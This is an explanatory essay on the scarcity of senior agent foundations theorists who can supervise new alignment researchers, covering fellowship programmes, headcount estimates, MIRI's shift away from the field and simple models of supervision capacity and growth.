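# The shortage of senior theorists who can supervise new alignment researchers

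## What is agent foundations, and what does a supervisor do for a newcomer?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, and keep doing it once the systems are more capable than people. Researchers treat it as a safety problem because a very capable system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage without malfunctioning.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that works mainly with definitions and proofs. Its researchers ask what an agent is, or what it means for something to have a goal, and they want answers precise enough to prove theorems about. They hope the theorems will hold for AI systems that nobody has built yet. The field is small, and few people have worked in it long enough to guide newcomers. The programmes that train new theorists depend on those few.

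### An example: must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents in a certain class must contain a model of their environment if they do well at many different tasks in it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could rely on a large stock of good reflexes instead.

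The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a chain of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such chains, and its depth *n* is the length of its longest chain. The running example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

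The proof treats the agent as something to question. Say an outsider wants to know how often a given action, in a given state, leads to one particular next state. The outsider sets an either-or goal: perform the action many times, and get that outcome either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, with the agent's first move committing it to one branch. A competent agent has to take the likelier branch whenever the gap between them is wide enough. So the outsider repeats the offer with different values of *k* and watches for the point where the agent switches. If it switches around *k* = 30 out of 100 attempts, the probability is near 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole table of probabilities, and that table is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. The error in each entry *P* obeys

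|estimated *P* − true *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, that allows an error of about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Agents that plan further ahead must therefore hold more accurate models. However, Richens and colleagues proved that nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of agents that aim only at the next state.

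Extracting an agent's world model helps fairly directly with safety, because it gives people a better chance of predicting what the agent will do.

### Neither quite mathematics nor quite science

Much of the work in that example came before the proof, in deciding what should count as a goal, as competence and as a model. In an older attempt at a similar question, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. According to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, their theorem does not imply that a regulator reconstructs the system's variables internally, and the proof has several shortcomings even for the more modest claim. The post offers a repaired version, in which a limit on how much information the regulator can carry forces it to build a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues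 (2025) noted that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, and asked instead how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds. Each of these treatments uses "model" in a different but reasonable sense.

A field is pre-paradigmatic when its members do not yet agree on its central problems, its methods or its standards of success. Alex Altair, who leads a small agent foundations group called Dovetail, calls agent foundations pre-paradigmatic. He writes in *About this wiki* that there are very few statements about the field that most of its researchers would accept without modification.

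In *Agent foundations*, Altair also compares the field with science and mathematics. Scientists start from observations and look for a theory that predicts more of them, while mathematicians start from axioms and need not describe the outside world. Agent foundations researchers want to understand agents, which are real, but they work almost entirely with mathematics and are not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair's precedent is Alan Turing, who wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Altair thinks Turing did not solve the problems he met in writing his 1936 paper by running experiments, and says he has never felt he needed an experiment himself. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he would not want anyone to create them to get data.

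A long reply underneath the post rejects nearly all of this. The critic argues that people find out whether a formalism corresponds to anything by running experiments, and that a theory of agency can already be tested on humans and today's AI models. The critic adds that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, though people remember the exceptions, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, which would make Turing's work a poor guide to formalising agency.

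The critic has a point about test cases. Richens and colleagues tested their extraction method on trained agents, and it recovered accurate models even from agents that badly violated the competence assumption. But they had to settle their definitions first, and the experiment could not have shown whether a table of transition probabilities was the right thing to call a model. A newcomer to agent foundations spends much of their time on questions like that.

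### Feedback in days and feedback in months

Suppose two newcomers start in the same week. One is an experimenter who wants to know whether a language model internally represents that a sentence is false. She trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity and has a result by Thursday. If the result is bad, she tries another part of the network on Friday.

A theorist may be looking for the right definition of a goal. A loose definition will attribute goals to a thermostat, and perhaps to a rock because it stays in place, while a strict one may exclude people because their wants conflict. The theorist can't measure which mistake is worse, and can write for two months before trying to prove something and finding that the definition doesn't help.

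Neel Nanda, who supervises newcomers to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), estimates in *My research process* that experimental results can arrive within hours or days, while learning whether the research idea was any good can take months. The slower feedback trains what he calls research taste, the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, starting with the choice of problem. Experimenters, like theorists, have to wait for this feedback, but they also get frequent quick results that keep them from drifting. Theorists get far less quick feedback, mostly from failed proofs and colleagues' objections.

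Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* explains why the four paid newcomers he led had produced no papers after three months. He writes that projects of the same length elsewhere do yield papers, but mostly when they have an empirical core, where researchers form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment, and write up the result even if it was a surprise. In agent foundations, onboarding alone takes about three months, and it seems to take longer than that to make any progress worth communicating. He concedes that his own lack of skill may be part of the reason, since he can think of people who have managed similar results in three months. Some of the fellows' early output explained existing work. For example, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* covers another paper on the world-model question.

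### Fellowships and streams

Many newcomers find a supervisor through a fellowship, a funded research or training programme of fixed length, usually two to six months. The people who go through it together are called a cohort. MATS, which has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, runs one of the larger fellowships, in Berkeley and London. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time.

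Large fellowships are divided into streams. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines a stream as organised around one research agenda and led by one or more mentors (the usual word for supervisors). Applicants to MATS choose a broad track, such as Theory, then apply to particular streams within it, and MATS makes the final matches using rankings from both sides. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a member of the programme's staff who helps with planning, coordination and getting unstuck.

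In the cohort now under way, who picks the project depends on the stream, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, and fellows have about a week to try them out before stating preferences. The Alignment Research Center is a non-profit that seeks a theoretical account of how neural networks work. There, mentor and fellow choose a project together, and it is not uncommon for them to meet for two or three hours a week.

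A small theory fellowship can consist of a single stream. For 2026, Dovetail advertised ten weeks of paid work for roughly four to six people under two leaders, with two to five meetings a week. It estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough of the field's concepts to see how they apply to the research problems, which leaves about four weeks of the fellowship.

### The five jobs of a supervisor

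In that time a supervisor does five things for a fellow: helps choose the problem, explains which approaches have failed and why, checks arguments, keeps the work relevant to alignment, and vouches for the fellow afterwards. Any proposed replacement, whether peers, courses, outside mathematicians or AI systems, has to do some of these jobs. It helps to know which of them a textbook, an experiment or a proof checker (a program, such as Lean, that verifies a formal proof step by step) could already do for a newcomer.

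A good choice of problem can look obvious in hindsight. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two assumptions from a theorem by Richens and colleagues: that the agent never acts at random, and that it sees the whole state of its environment. The problem was well defined and within reach, and its answer was uncertain. In computing, randomness sometimes substitutes for understanding. The randomised Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers uses well-known facts about modular arithmetic, whereas the deterministic AKS algorithm uses deeper algebra. An agent might similarly have used randomness to do without a world model. Cifuentes showed that it cannot, at least while its failure rate stays under one half, though the model that an outsider can recover is less accurate.

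A textbook could list open extensions of known theorems, and Dovetail gives applicants one-page write-ups of example problems, but these only cover problems that someone has already put into mathematical form. Dovetail calls many of its ideas "pre-mathematical", meaning that the first task is to find a formalism for them. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on what he regards as the hard core of alignment, tells newcomers in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* that they cannot read up on what the problems are, because no list exists. He is also wary of newcomers who defer too much to their elders. An experiment may show whether a newcomer chose a good problem, but only months later, and a proof checker cannot show this.

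A supervisor can tell a newcomer which approaches have already failed. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo by one of MATS's directors, argues that mentors hold a lot of unwritten knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, and that people with mentors avoid predictable mistakes. Papers are a weak substitute because, as Nanda notes, they suffer from publication bias. A textbook could in principle supply much of this knowledge. It would include accounts like the post on the good regulator theorem, which helps newcomers avoid a mistake. But somebody has to write these accounts, and TsviBT complains that when researchers do share what they have learned, others do not build on it. Experiments teach newcomers only about their own failures, one at a time, and a proof checker rejects a bad step without giving any reason to abandon the approach.

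A supervisor checks a newcomer's arguments, and a proof checker ought to be good at this. Altair tried to hire contractors to write up two classic results in Lean, one of them the good regulator theorem. Plenty of people were interested, but he dropped the idea because it looked far too expensive for what it would deliver. Cheaper formalisation would make this more worthwhile, but only for part of the job. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but a reader can still misunderstand a valid theorem, for example by taking "is a model of the system" to mean more than the theorem says. Textbooks teach people to prove things, and Dovetail expects its fellows to arrive with that skill. A small computed example will sometimes expose a false conjecture. The supervisor still needs to ask whether the definitions mean what the fellow thinks they mean.

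A supervisor can help a newcomer keep their work relevant to alignment. According to *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency*, probably the most common mistake among people entering the field is to have no model of the main obstacles to alignment or of how their work would address them. This is especially easy in mathematics, because a lemma can be interesting for its own sake. TsviBT suspects that the experts drift too. He writes that if alignment were a journey to the moon starting from ancient Greek technology, most agent foundations would be like mathematicians playing around, which is healthy and would eventually lead to calculus, but very slowly. A textbook can explain the danger, but neither it nor a proof checker can tell whether a particular lemma is relevant to alignment. Experiments could easily test this if theories of agency should already apply to current models,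 but that is disputed under Altair's post. If Altair is right that current models do not display the phenomenon, experiments on them would not show whether the work is relevant.

A supervisor also vouches for the newcomer. MATS fellows who want to stay on for a further 6 to 12 months need their mentor's endorsement, which the programme weighs together with a double-blind review of their written plan and poster. An older edition of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the executive usually defers to the mentor's endorsement and that funders probably do the same. No book or program can vouch for a newcomer. A published result can partly replace an endorsement, and an experimenter has a fair chance of getting one out of a fellowship. Dovetail, however, asks its fellows for only some kind of write-up after ten weeks, on the grounds that big results take longer. A funder who cannot judge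 an unfinished definition then has little to go on except the supervisor's word.

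## How many people can supervise research in agent foundations?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 604 full-time equivalents (FTE) in technical AI safety, of which only eight, or about 1.3%, are in agent foundations. It lists 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in September 2025, and gives each one a research category. Three of the active organisations fall under agent foundations: Dovetail with 5 FTE, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. CORAL develops the theorist Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute alone has 50 FTE.

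McAleese lists a fourth organisation in the category, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with 10 FTE and a closing date of 2024. On these figures, agent foundations shrank from 18 FTE to 8 while technical safety as a whole grew by about 21% a year.

### What the eight leaves out, and whom it includes

McAleese looked for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its research output, and he describes the final number as an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while McAleese had estimated 30. An error of that size would hardly matter in a total of 604, but when the groups have five, two and one members, misjudging by two people changes the total by a quarter.

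An academic working on technical safety objected, in a comment on another edition of McAleese's post, that he had counted only the people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out researchers who do the work without the label. McAleese agreed. His count also omits most independent researchers. It has one-person entries for Steve Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, but none for Abram Demski or John Wentworth, who both have their own research agendas. Other theorists are counted in different categories. McAleese lists Timaeus (8 FTE) and Simplex (2 FTE) under interpretability, though both do mathematics that some people would call agent foundations, and he gives the Alignment Research Center (4 FTE) its own category.

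Another reader suspected that the whole survey was too low by 50–100%, because McAleese's estimates for past years had risen so much since his 2022 survey. His estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. But part of that rise came from a change of method. The old model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew, while the new one assumes that it has had its 2025 staff size since it was founded. The rise is therefore poor evidence for a correction of any particular size, though the missing independent researchers suggest that there are more than eight theorists.

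There may be fewer than eight supervisors, because an FTE can be a student. Dovetail's *Contributors* page named five people in May 2025, the same as McAleese's FTE count for the group. They were Alex Altair, two undergraduates, a master's student, and Alfred Harwood, a physicist who had become interested in agent foundations in January 2024. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a yearly survey of research agendas, Altair estimated that the group averaged about 2 FTE that year. Only he was in a position to supervise the others, so if everyone at CORAL and Orthogonal could supervise, the eight FTEs would include four supervisors.

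### How MIRI gave up agent foundations

MIRI accounted for more of McAleese's agent foundations FTEs than the other three organisations combined. Its research team ended in 2024, but MIRI itself did not close, contrary to what his table suggests. He also lists it among the non-technical organisations, with 5 FTE doing advocacy.

MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI, agent foundations was its main focus from 2013 until 2017, when a set of engineering-heavy projects took over. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the newer push had "largely failed". MIRI continued both lines of research on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022, but the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

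This means McAleese's ten FTEs may include people from the engineering projects, because he puts all of MIRI's research in one category. It also means the field's largest employer had stopped trying to add theorists some years before it let its existing ones go.

In 2023, MIRI changed strategy and put policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. ChatGPT had also made policymakers more willing to listen, so an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI looked more achievable. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that it was still supporting various technical research programmes.

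The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. They praised the team's work but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

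One commenter asked why MIRI would stop sponsoring agent foundations research while seeking a halt to AI development, since a halt would give people time to do that research. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. He considered the research's existence a net benefit. Another reason appears in a footnote to the strategy update, which says that Soares and Yudkowsky believe people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition. On that view, a halt would give people time to produce better theorists.

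MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the change in another note to the update, arguing that research was its greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that would support regulation.

MIRI's end-of-year update (2024) dates the start of the retreat to late 2020 and 2021, so the departures completed a process that had been under way for more than three years.

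### Where MIRI's theorists went

MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Demski, who had written *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, described the change in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. When he wrote it, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications then took up more. He set up a page where readers could pay for his work directly, though he did not expect it to become his main income.

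Someone who was helping the team find a new home at first thought MIRI's decision was really bad and drafted an open letter against it. He changed his mind after talking to the team. He reasoned that an independent institution could raise its own money and set its own agenda, whereas MIRI was not hopeful about the work. The team had not yet settled on a leader or an agenda, and he expected most of its members to start out as individuals under an umbrella organisation.

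Two years later, MATS's website lists Demski as an independent researcher in Grand Rapids. He leads a stream on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, starting with the simpler but still difficult case of an agent that has to trust itself. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked at MIRI, is among the people named under two theory agendas on the website of Shallow Review, the 2025 edition of the yearly survey.

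MIRI's exit does not seem to have removed these two people from the field, although a reader of McAleese's table might think it had. They did lose their salaries, however. A theorist with a job at an institute can give a spare afternoon to a newcomer, but in the summer of 2024 Demski was spending his spare afternoons on applications.

### Where does the field end?

The number of senior theorists depends heavily on what counts as agent foundations. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* uses the name for conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, in contrast to "old-school MIRI-type" agent foundations, which draws on decision theory and logic. One of its three contributors argues for the wider scope because every theory leaves out some detail and nobody yet knows which details of agency are safe to leave out, so it is better to have several theories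 that leave out different things. Another wonders whether the wider field needs a new name.

A narrow definition takes in three lines of work:

- decision theory, which asks how an agent ought to choose, including when other agents can predict its choice;
- embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and made of the same stuff;
- learning-theoretic work, above all Kosoy's agenda. Shallow Review's *Theory* page describes its aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want, and that specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned.

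A broad definition of agent foundations also includes natural abstractions, computational mechanics and singular learning theory. Research on natural abstractions studies whether different minds observing the same world will arrive at the same concepts. Computational mechanics, a theory that originated in physics, describes what a system has to keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. Singular learning theory uses geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn.

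People in the last two areas routinely test their mathematics on neural networks. The Simplex researchers, for example, found that networks trained to predict the next word or symbol internally represent the beliefs an ideal predictor would hold about the hidden state of whatever produced the text. Such tests give newcomers some of the quick feedback that decision theorists lack. This difference in methods also means that an expert in singular learning theory may not be able to help someone who is stuck on how an agent should reason about copies of itself.

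### Names on the 2026 lists

A senior theorist is someone with an original result or research agenda in agent foundations who can judge whether a newcomer's problem and proof are worth pursuing. Demski tells applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, and that a strong mathematician without philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. A supervisor would also need both skills.

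MATS has no general shortage of supervisors. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives 100 mentors for 120 fellows. But hardly any of them work on agent foundations in the narrow sense. For the autumn cohort, the theory track at MATS has eight streams, and only Demski's describes itself as agent foundations. The others are about:

- explaining how neural networks behave (the Alignment Research Center);
- deep learning phenomena in simplified models;
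- making AI better at questions that have no clear right answer;
- AI welfare;
- AI systems that can prove their outputs correct;
- how agents model, merge with and threaten one another;
- computational mechanics, led by Simplex's Paul Riechers and Adam Shai.

Simplex's stream belongs to the broad field, and the stream on interacting agents is at least close to it. In May 2026, MATS also advertised a singular learning theory stream with two mentors in its theory track.

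The other theory programmes add few supervisors in agent foundations, narrowly defined. Kosoy was a mentor for the 2026 summer fellowship at Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS. Dovetail adds Altair and his co-leader.

Most of the 26 people who were announced as mentors or mentored at AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar held near Prague in the spring, should stay out of the narrow count. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* announced twelve mentors by name for up to 30 participants. Nineteen people mentored there, only five of them from the announced twelve. Shallow Review puts Byrnes under brain-like AI, Lucius Bushnaq under reverse-engineering neural networks, Vojta Kovařík under theory for groups of interacting AIs, and Richard Ngo under alternatives to thinking about alignment one agent at a time. They are established researchers, but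 in neighbouring subjects. The seminar was also meant to teach existing ideas rather than produce new research, so having mentored there is little evidence that someone can judge an unfinished theorem.

Some mentors also appear on more than one programme's list. Demski mentored for MATS in both summer and autumn and for AFFINE, and Kosoy mentored for Principles of Intelligence and AFFINE. Including Altair at Dovetail, three people account for six places on these lists.

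| Theorists | Area | Known to mentor in 2026 for |
|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Embedded agency, trust between agents | MATS, AFFINE |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Learning-theoretic agenda | Principles of Intelligence, AFFINE |
| Alex Altair and Dovetail's second leader | Structure of agents | Dovetail |
| Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat | Embedded agency, logic | – |
| Diffractor (a pseudonym), Gergely Szűcs | Learning-theoretic agenda | – |
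| Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | Computational mechanics | MATS |
| Two mentors of one stream | Singular learning theory | MATS (advertised in May) |
| John Wentworth, David Lorell, Paul Colognese, Fernando Rosas | Natural abstractions | – |

The first five rows cover the narrow field, which has eight people, four of whom are known to be supervising newcomers through a programme this year. Adding the last three rows gives the broad field, which has sixteen people, eight of whom are supervising.

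The narrow total equals McAleese's, but the people counted are largely different. His count includes four of Altair's junior staff and omits Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat.

### How much weight the counts can bear

The narrow count of active supervisors is more reliable because it has few enough names to debate each one. Demski and Kosoy belong on it by any standard. Altair qualifies because he has guided newcomers through his own research programme, though he has said that inexperience may have held his fellows back. The case for his co-leader is weaker. If a well-known result were required, only Demski and Kosoy would count.

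The count probably also misses some people. Some theorists supervise privately, and some academic philosophers and game theorists could judge a decision theory problem but have never applied to mentor for a safety programme. Elliott Thornley, whom AFFINE announced as a mentor, is one plausible addition. Shallow Review lists him under formal models that predict how powerful AI systems will behave, a topic on the edge of the narrow field. Adding a few such people would raise the number of active supervisors to six or seven, and reaching twenty would take many more.

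The count of four people in the narrow rows with no programme beside them is less certain. Shallow Review names Diffractor and Szűcs alongside Kosoy and lists their agenda at 3 FTE, compared with McAleese's 2 for CORAL. People named there work on the agenda, but they may not be able or willing to supervise a newcomer.

The broad count deserves much less trust because it depends on where one draws the boundary and on who happened to advertise a stream. Including Iliad, an organisation that draws mathematicians into alignment theory, would probably add several names to the broad count and few to the narrow one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) offers a rough check. It gives FTE ranges for eight theory agendas, two of which, on neural networks and on guarantees for safety methods, fall outside even the broad field. The ranges add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, but six of the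 eight are "1–10", some people appear under more than one agenda, and the entry for agent foundations itself has no estimate. The review also states that its compilers are specialists in almost none of what it covers and spent about two hours on each entry.

Sixteen is therefore closer to a minimum for the broad field, and the real figure could easily be twice as high. The extra supervisors would not help every newcomer equally. Someone who wants to work on singular learning theory can choose among the staff of Timaeus and check much of their own work by running experiments, while someone who wants to work on embedded agency through MATS this autumn can apply to Demski.

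## How many newcomers can one theorist supervise well?

A stream with one supervisor can take only as many fellows as that person has time to supervise. Altair learned roughly how many he could handle when he ran Dovetail's first fellowship alone in the winter of 2024–25.

### Four fellows on four projects

Altair had led newcomers once before, on an unpaid three-month research project at AI Safety Camp. Most of that time went to teaching them the background. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund then let him pay people who cared more about agent foundations.

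Fourteen people applied to the Dovetail fellowship. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow carried over from the camp project. In his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he explains that he turned some applicants down because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. The second reason is more worrying, because it means an inexperienced supervisor has to turn away the people closest to becoming supervisors themselves.

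The fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February their pay came to about $24,000, so they had worked roughly 1,000 hours in total, or about 240 each. That is six full-time weeks spread over three months. Dovetail now allows about six weeks for onboarding. If that estimate is right and means full-time weeks, the first cohort had used up its paid hours at about the point where research could start. This would explain why Altair thought onboarding took three months and why he had no papers to report.

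The fellows wrote eight longer posts. Four explained existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that nobody had formalised yet. Altair encouraged the explainers because writing one shows the writer where their understanding stops, though he admits they take time away from new results.

He had also let people work on whatever interested them most, which left him with four separate projects. He admits that he could not keep track of four people's technical work, although he had handed out the projects himself. This made him less useful to the fellows, who also collaborated less with one another. He suspects that some of them would have been just as happy with a different project, so he could have arranged for people to work together. The group met every week, but mostly for check-ins too brief for anyone to follow the other projects. He wishes he had asked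 the fellows to present their work to each other a few weeks in.

Altair cites his trouble with four projects, and his lack of a result after three years of research, as evidence about his mathematical ability. So four may be too many for him and manageable for someone else. But he fell behind even though he had picked the area and knew the problems.

### Later cohorts and other streams

For the next winter Altair had a co-leader, Alfred Harwood, and at least seven fellows. Five of them appear in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, with talks on:

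- extending the theorem that general agents contain world models;
- world models more broadly;
- computational mechanics;
- the structure that robust finite policies must have;
- the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising a total of rewards.

At least two others worked on natural abstractions and on which agents a finite-state machine can describe. Each leader therefore had three or four fellows, who worked on nearly as many subjects as there were people. Altair did not apply his conclusions about shared projects very strictly.

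One of the seven, Santiago Cifuentes, produced a paper. He started in November 2025 and presented his extension of the world-model theorem on 31 January 2026. So a theorist can sometimes get a new result in three months, at least when someone else has already settled the definitions and the proof technique. The other six worked on subjects with less of that groundwork.

For summer 2026, Dovetail cut the ratio to two or three fellows per leader. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing for applicants, offers one-on-one mentorship, regular meetings and a paid proposal stage, which presumably lets the leaders see how applicants approach a problem before committing ten weeks to them.

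MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor across all its subjects this summer, though some mentors share a stream and most do not supervise theory. AFFINE had at most about 1.6 participants per mentor. MATS promises an hour or more of meetings a week, and two or three hours are common at the Alignment Research Center. A theorist who supervises well also spends much of the week on work between meetings.

### A time budget

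A rough formula for the number of fellows a supervisor can take, *n*, is

*n* = (*H* − *f*) / (*c* + *r*)

where *H* is the hours a week the supervisor can give to supervision, *f* is fixed overhead such as admissions and programme meetings, *c* is contact time per fellow, and *r* is the time spent reading and checking each fellow's work.

Suppose that a theorist with their own research to do can spare 15 hours a week, of which 3 go on overhead. If each fellow takes one hour of the theorist's time for a meeting and three for reading, the theorist can supervise *n* = (15 − 3) / (1 + 3) = 3 fellows.

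Three hours of reading can be too little even for a short proof. Say a fellow sends two pages proving that every agent of a certain kind must contain a model of its environment. Checking the steps might take an hour. The supervisor then has to work out whether the definition of "model" is useful, perhaps by trying it on a thermostat or on an agent that succeeds by luck, and whether somebody tried the same idea years ago and gave up on it. If the definition fails, the supervisor also has to find something better to suggest before the next meeting.

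The answer changes a good deal with the inputs, all of which are illustrative:

| Situation | *H* | *f* | *c* | *r* | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two and a half hours of meetings per fellow | 15 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Supervising for two programmes at once | 15 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| A leader who does almost no research | 30 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.75 |

The third row matters because the same few theorists appear on several programmes' lists, and a second programme adds another set of applications and meetings to the same working week. Altair has considered the option in the fourth row. After the first fellowship, he leaned slightly towards leading people instead of doing research himself. That would more than double the places, but a supervisor who stops doing research may slowly lose the judgement that made their supervision valuable.

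With the starting values, four fellows on four projects would take 19 hours a week to supervise. Altair's fellows worked about half-time, so they presumably gave him less to read. He still had to remember four sets of definitions, which takes about as much effort whether a fellow works 20 hours or 40.

Averages also don't show when the work arrives. In a ten-week fellowship with six weeks of onboarding, a supervisor may spend only an hour a week reading each fellow's notes at first, then six hours a week once the fellow starts proving things. The average is still three hours. But three fellows who start together would need 9 hours a week of the supervisor's time for six weeks and 24 hours a week for the last four, well over 15. The supervisor would be short of time when the fellows' work most needed checking. Staggered start dates would spread this load. Dovetail's winter fellows finished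 at different times, although most small programmes find it simpler to start everyone together.

### Sharing a problem

Altair's remedy, putting fellows on the same project, works by lowering *r*. Reading time has two parts. The supervisor has to understand the project, including its definitions and the attempts that failed, and then has to check what each person has done. If the first part takes *p* hours a week per project, the second takes *q* hours per fellow, and *k* fellows share each project, then

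*r* = *p*/*k* + *q*

With *p* = 2 and *q* = 1, a fellow working alone costs three hours of reading, as before. A pair costs two hours each:

| Fellows on each project | *r* | *n* |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 4 |
| All of them | 1.4 | 5 |

Pairing fellows therefore adds one place, and putting everyone on a single project adds two. Even if following the project took no time, the supervisor could take only six fellows, because each would still need an hour of checking and an hour of conversation. An AI system that reliably checked proofs would reduce the checking time, *q*, and joint meetings would reduce the conversation time, *c*.

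Sharing a problem has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. If the supervisor picks a bad problem, the whole cohort loses its ten weeks, whereas with separate projects the other three fellows would still have had a chance. Variety is useful in a field that has not agreed on its central problems. Joint work also makes it harder for the supervisor to vouch for anyone, since a funder will want to know who had the idea. Some fellows arrive with their own question and would do worse on someone else's. Pairs look like a sensible compromise, since they get half the gain in the number of places and still let the supervisor try more than one problem.

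### How fast could the number of supervisors grow?

A supervisor with three places matters more if some of the fellows go on to supervise others. Suppose that each supervisor takes *m* fellows a year, that a share *s* of those fellows become supervisors the next year, and that a share *d* of existing supervisors leave. Then

yearly growth = *m* × *s* − *d*

As an illustration, ten supervisors with three fellows each train 30 people a year. If 10% of the fellows become supervisors and 10% of the supervisors leave, the number of supervisors grows by 20%, from ten to twelve. With the same departures, it grows by only 5% if 5% of the fellows become supervisors, and it shrinks if fewer than one fellow in thirty does.

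A fellow is unlikely to be ready to supervise after a year, though. If becoming ready takes three more years, this year's new supervisors come from the fellows of four years ago, when there were fewer supervisors to train them. The yearly growth factor *g* then satisfies *g* = 0.9 + 0.3/*g*³, which gives *g* ≈ 1.12, or growth of about 12% a year.

| Fellows who become supervisors | Time until they can supervise | Long-run yearly growth | Supervisors after ten years |
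|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Next year | 20% | 62 |
| 5% | Next year | 5% | 16 |
| 10% | Three further years | About 12% | 19 |

Ten supervisors growing at 12% a year would reach about 30, but the last row ends at 19 because the calculation starts with no former fellows on their way to becoming supervisors. For the first three years supervisors leave and none arrive, so their number falls from ten to about seven before recovering. A funder who judged such a programme after three years would see only the decline.

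Real fellows may sometimes be quicker. Harwood became interested in agent foundations in January 2024 and was co-leading Dovetail's fellows by November 2025. Whether he counts as a senior theorist depends on how strictly one applies the term, and so do the model's results. A looser standard raises *s* and shortens the wait, but it makes the later supervisors less experienced than the earlier ones.

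Agent foundations has so few people that luck matters too. Four supervisors with three fellows each would train twelve people a year. If each fellow has a 10% chance of becoming a supervisor, in about 28% of years none of them will. If the chance is 5%, none will in more than half of years.

The model assumes that all supervisors are equally good and that a fellow's chances do not depend on how many other fellows the supervisor has taken on. Agent foundations is far too young a field to test either assumption, but mathematics has a century of records.

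### Does it matter who the supervisor is?

Comparing good departments with bad ones can't settle this question, because talented students choose the good ones. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) avoids this problem by studying what happened to doctoral students after the Nazi government expelled mathematics professors from German universities.

In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, about 18%, because they were Jewish or because it considered them politically unreliable. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen professors and Berlin five of thirteen, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country, so they could not keep supervising unofficially, and universities took years to fill their posts.

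Waldinger traced the whole careers of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932, and measured a department's quality by its professors' average score. Dismissals did not always lower that average. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven professors and its average rose, because the three had scored below their colleagues. This variation helped him separate the effect of having worse professors from the effect of having fewer.

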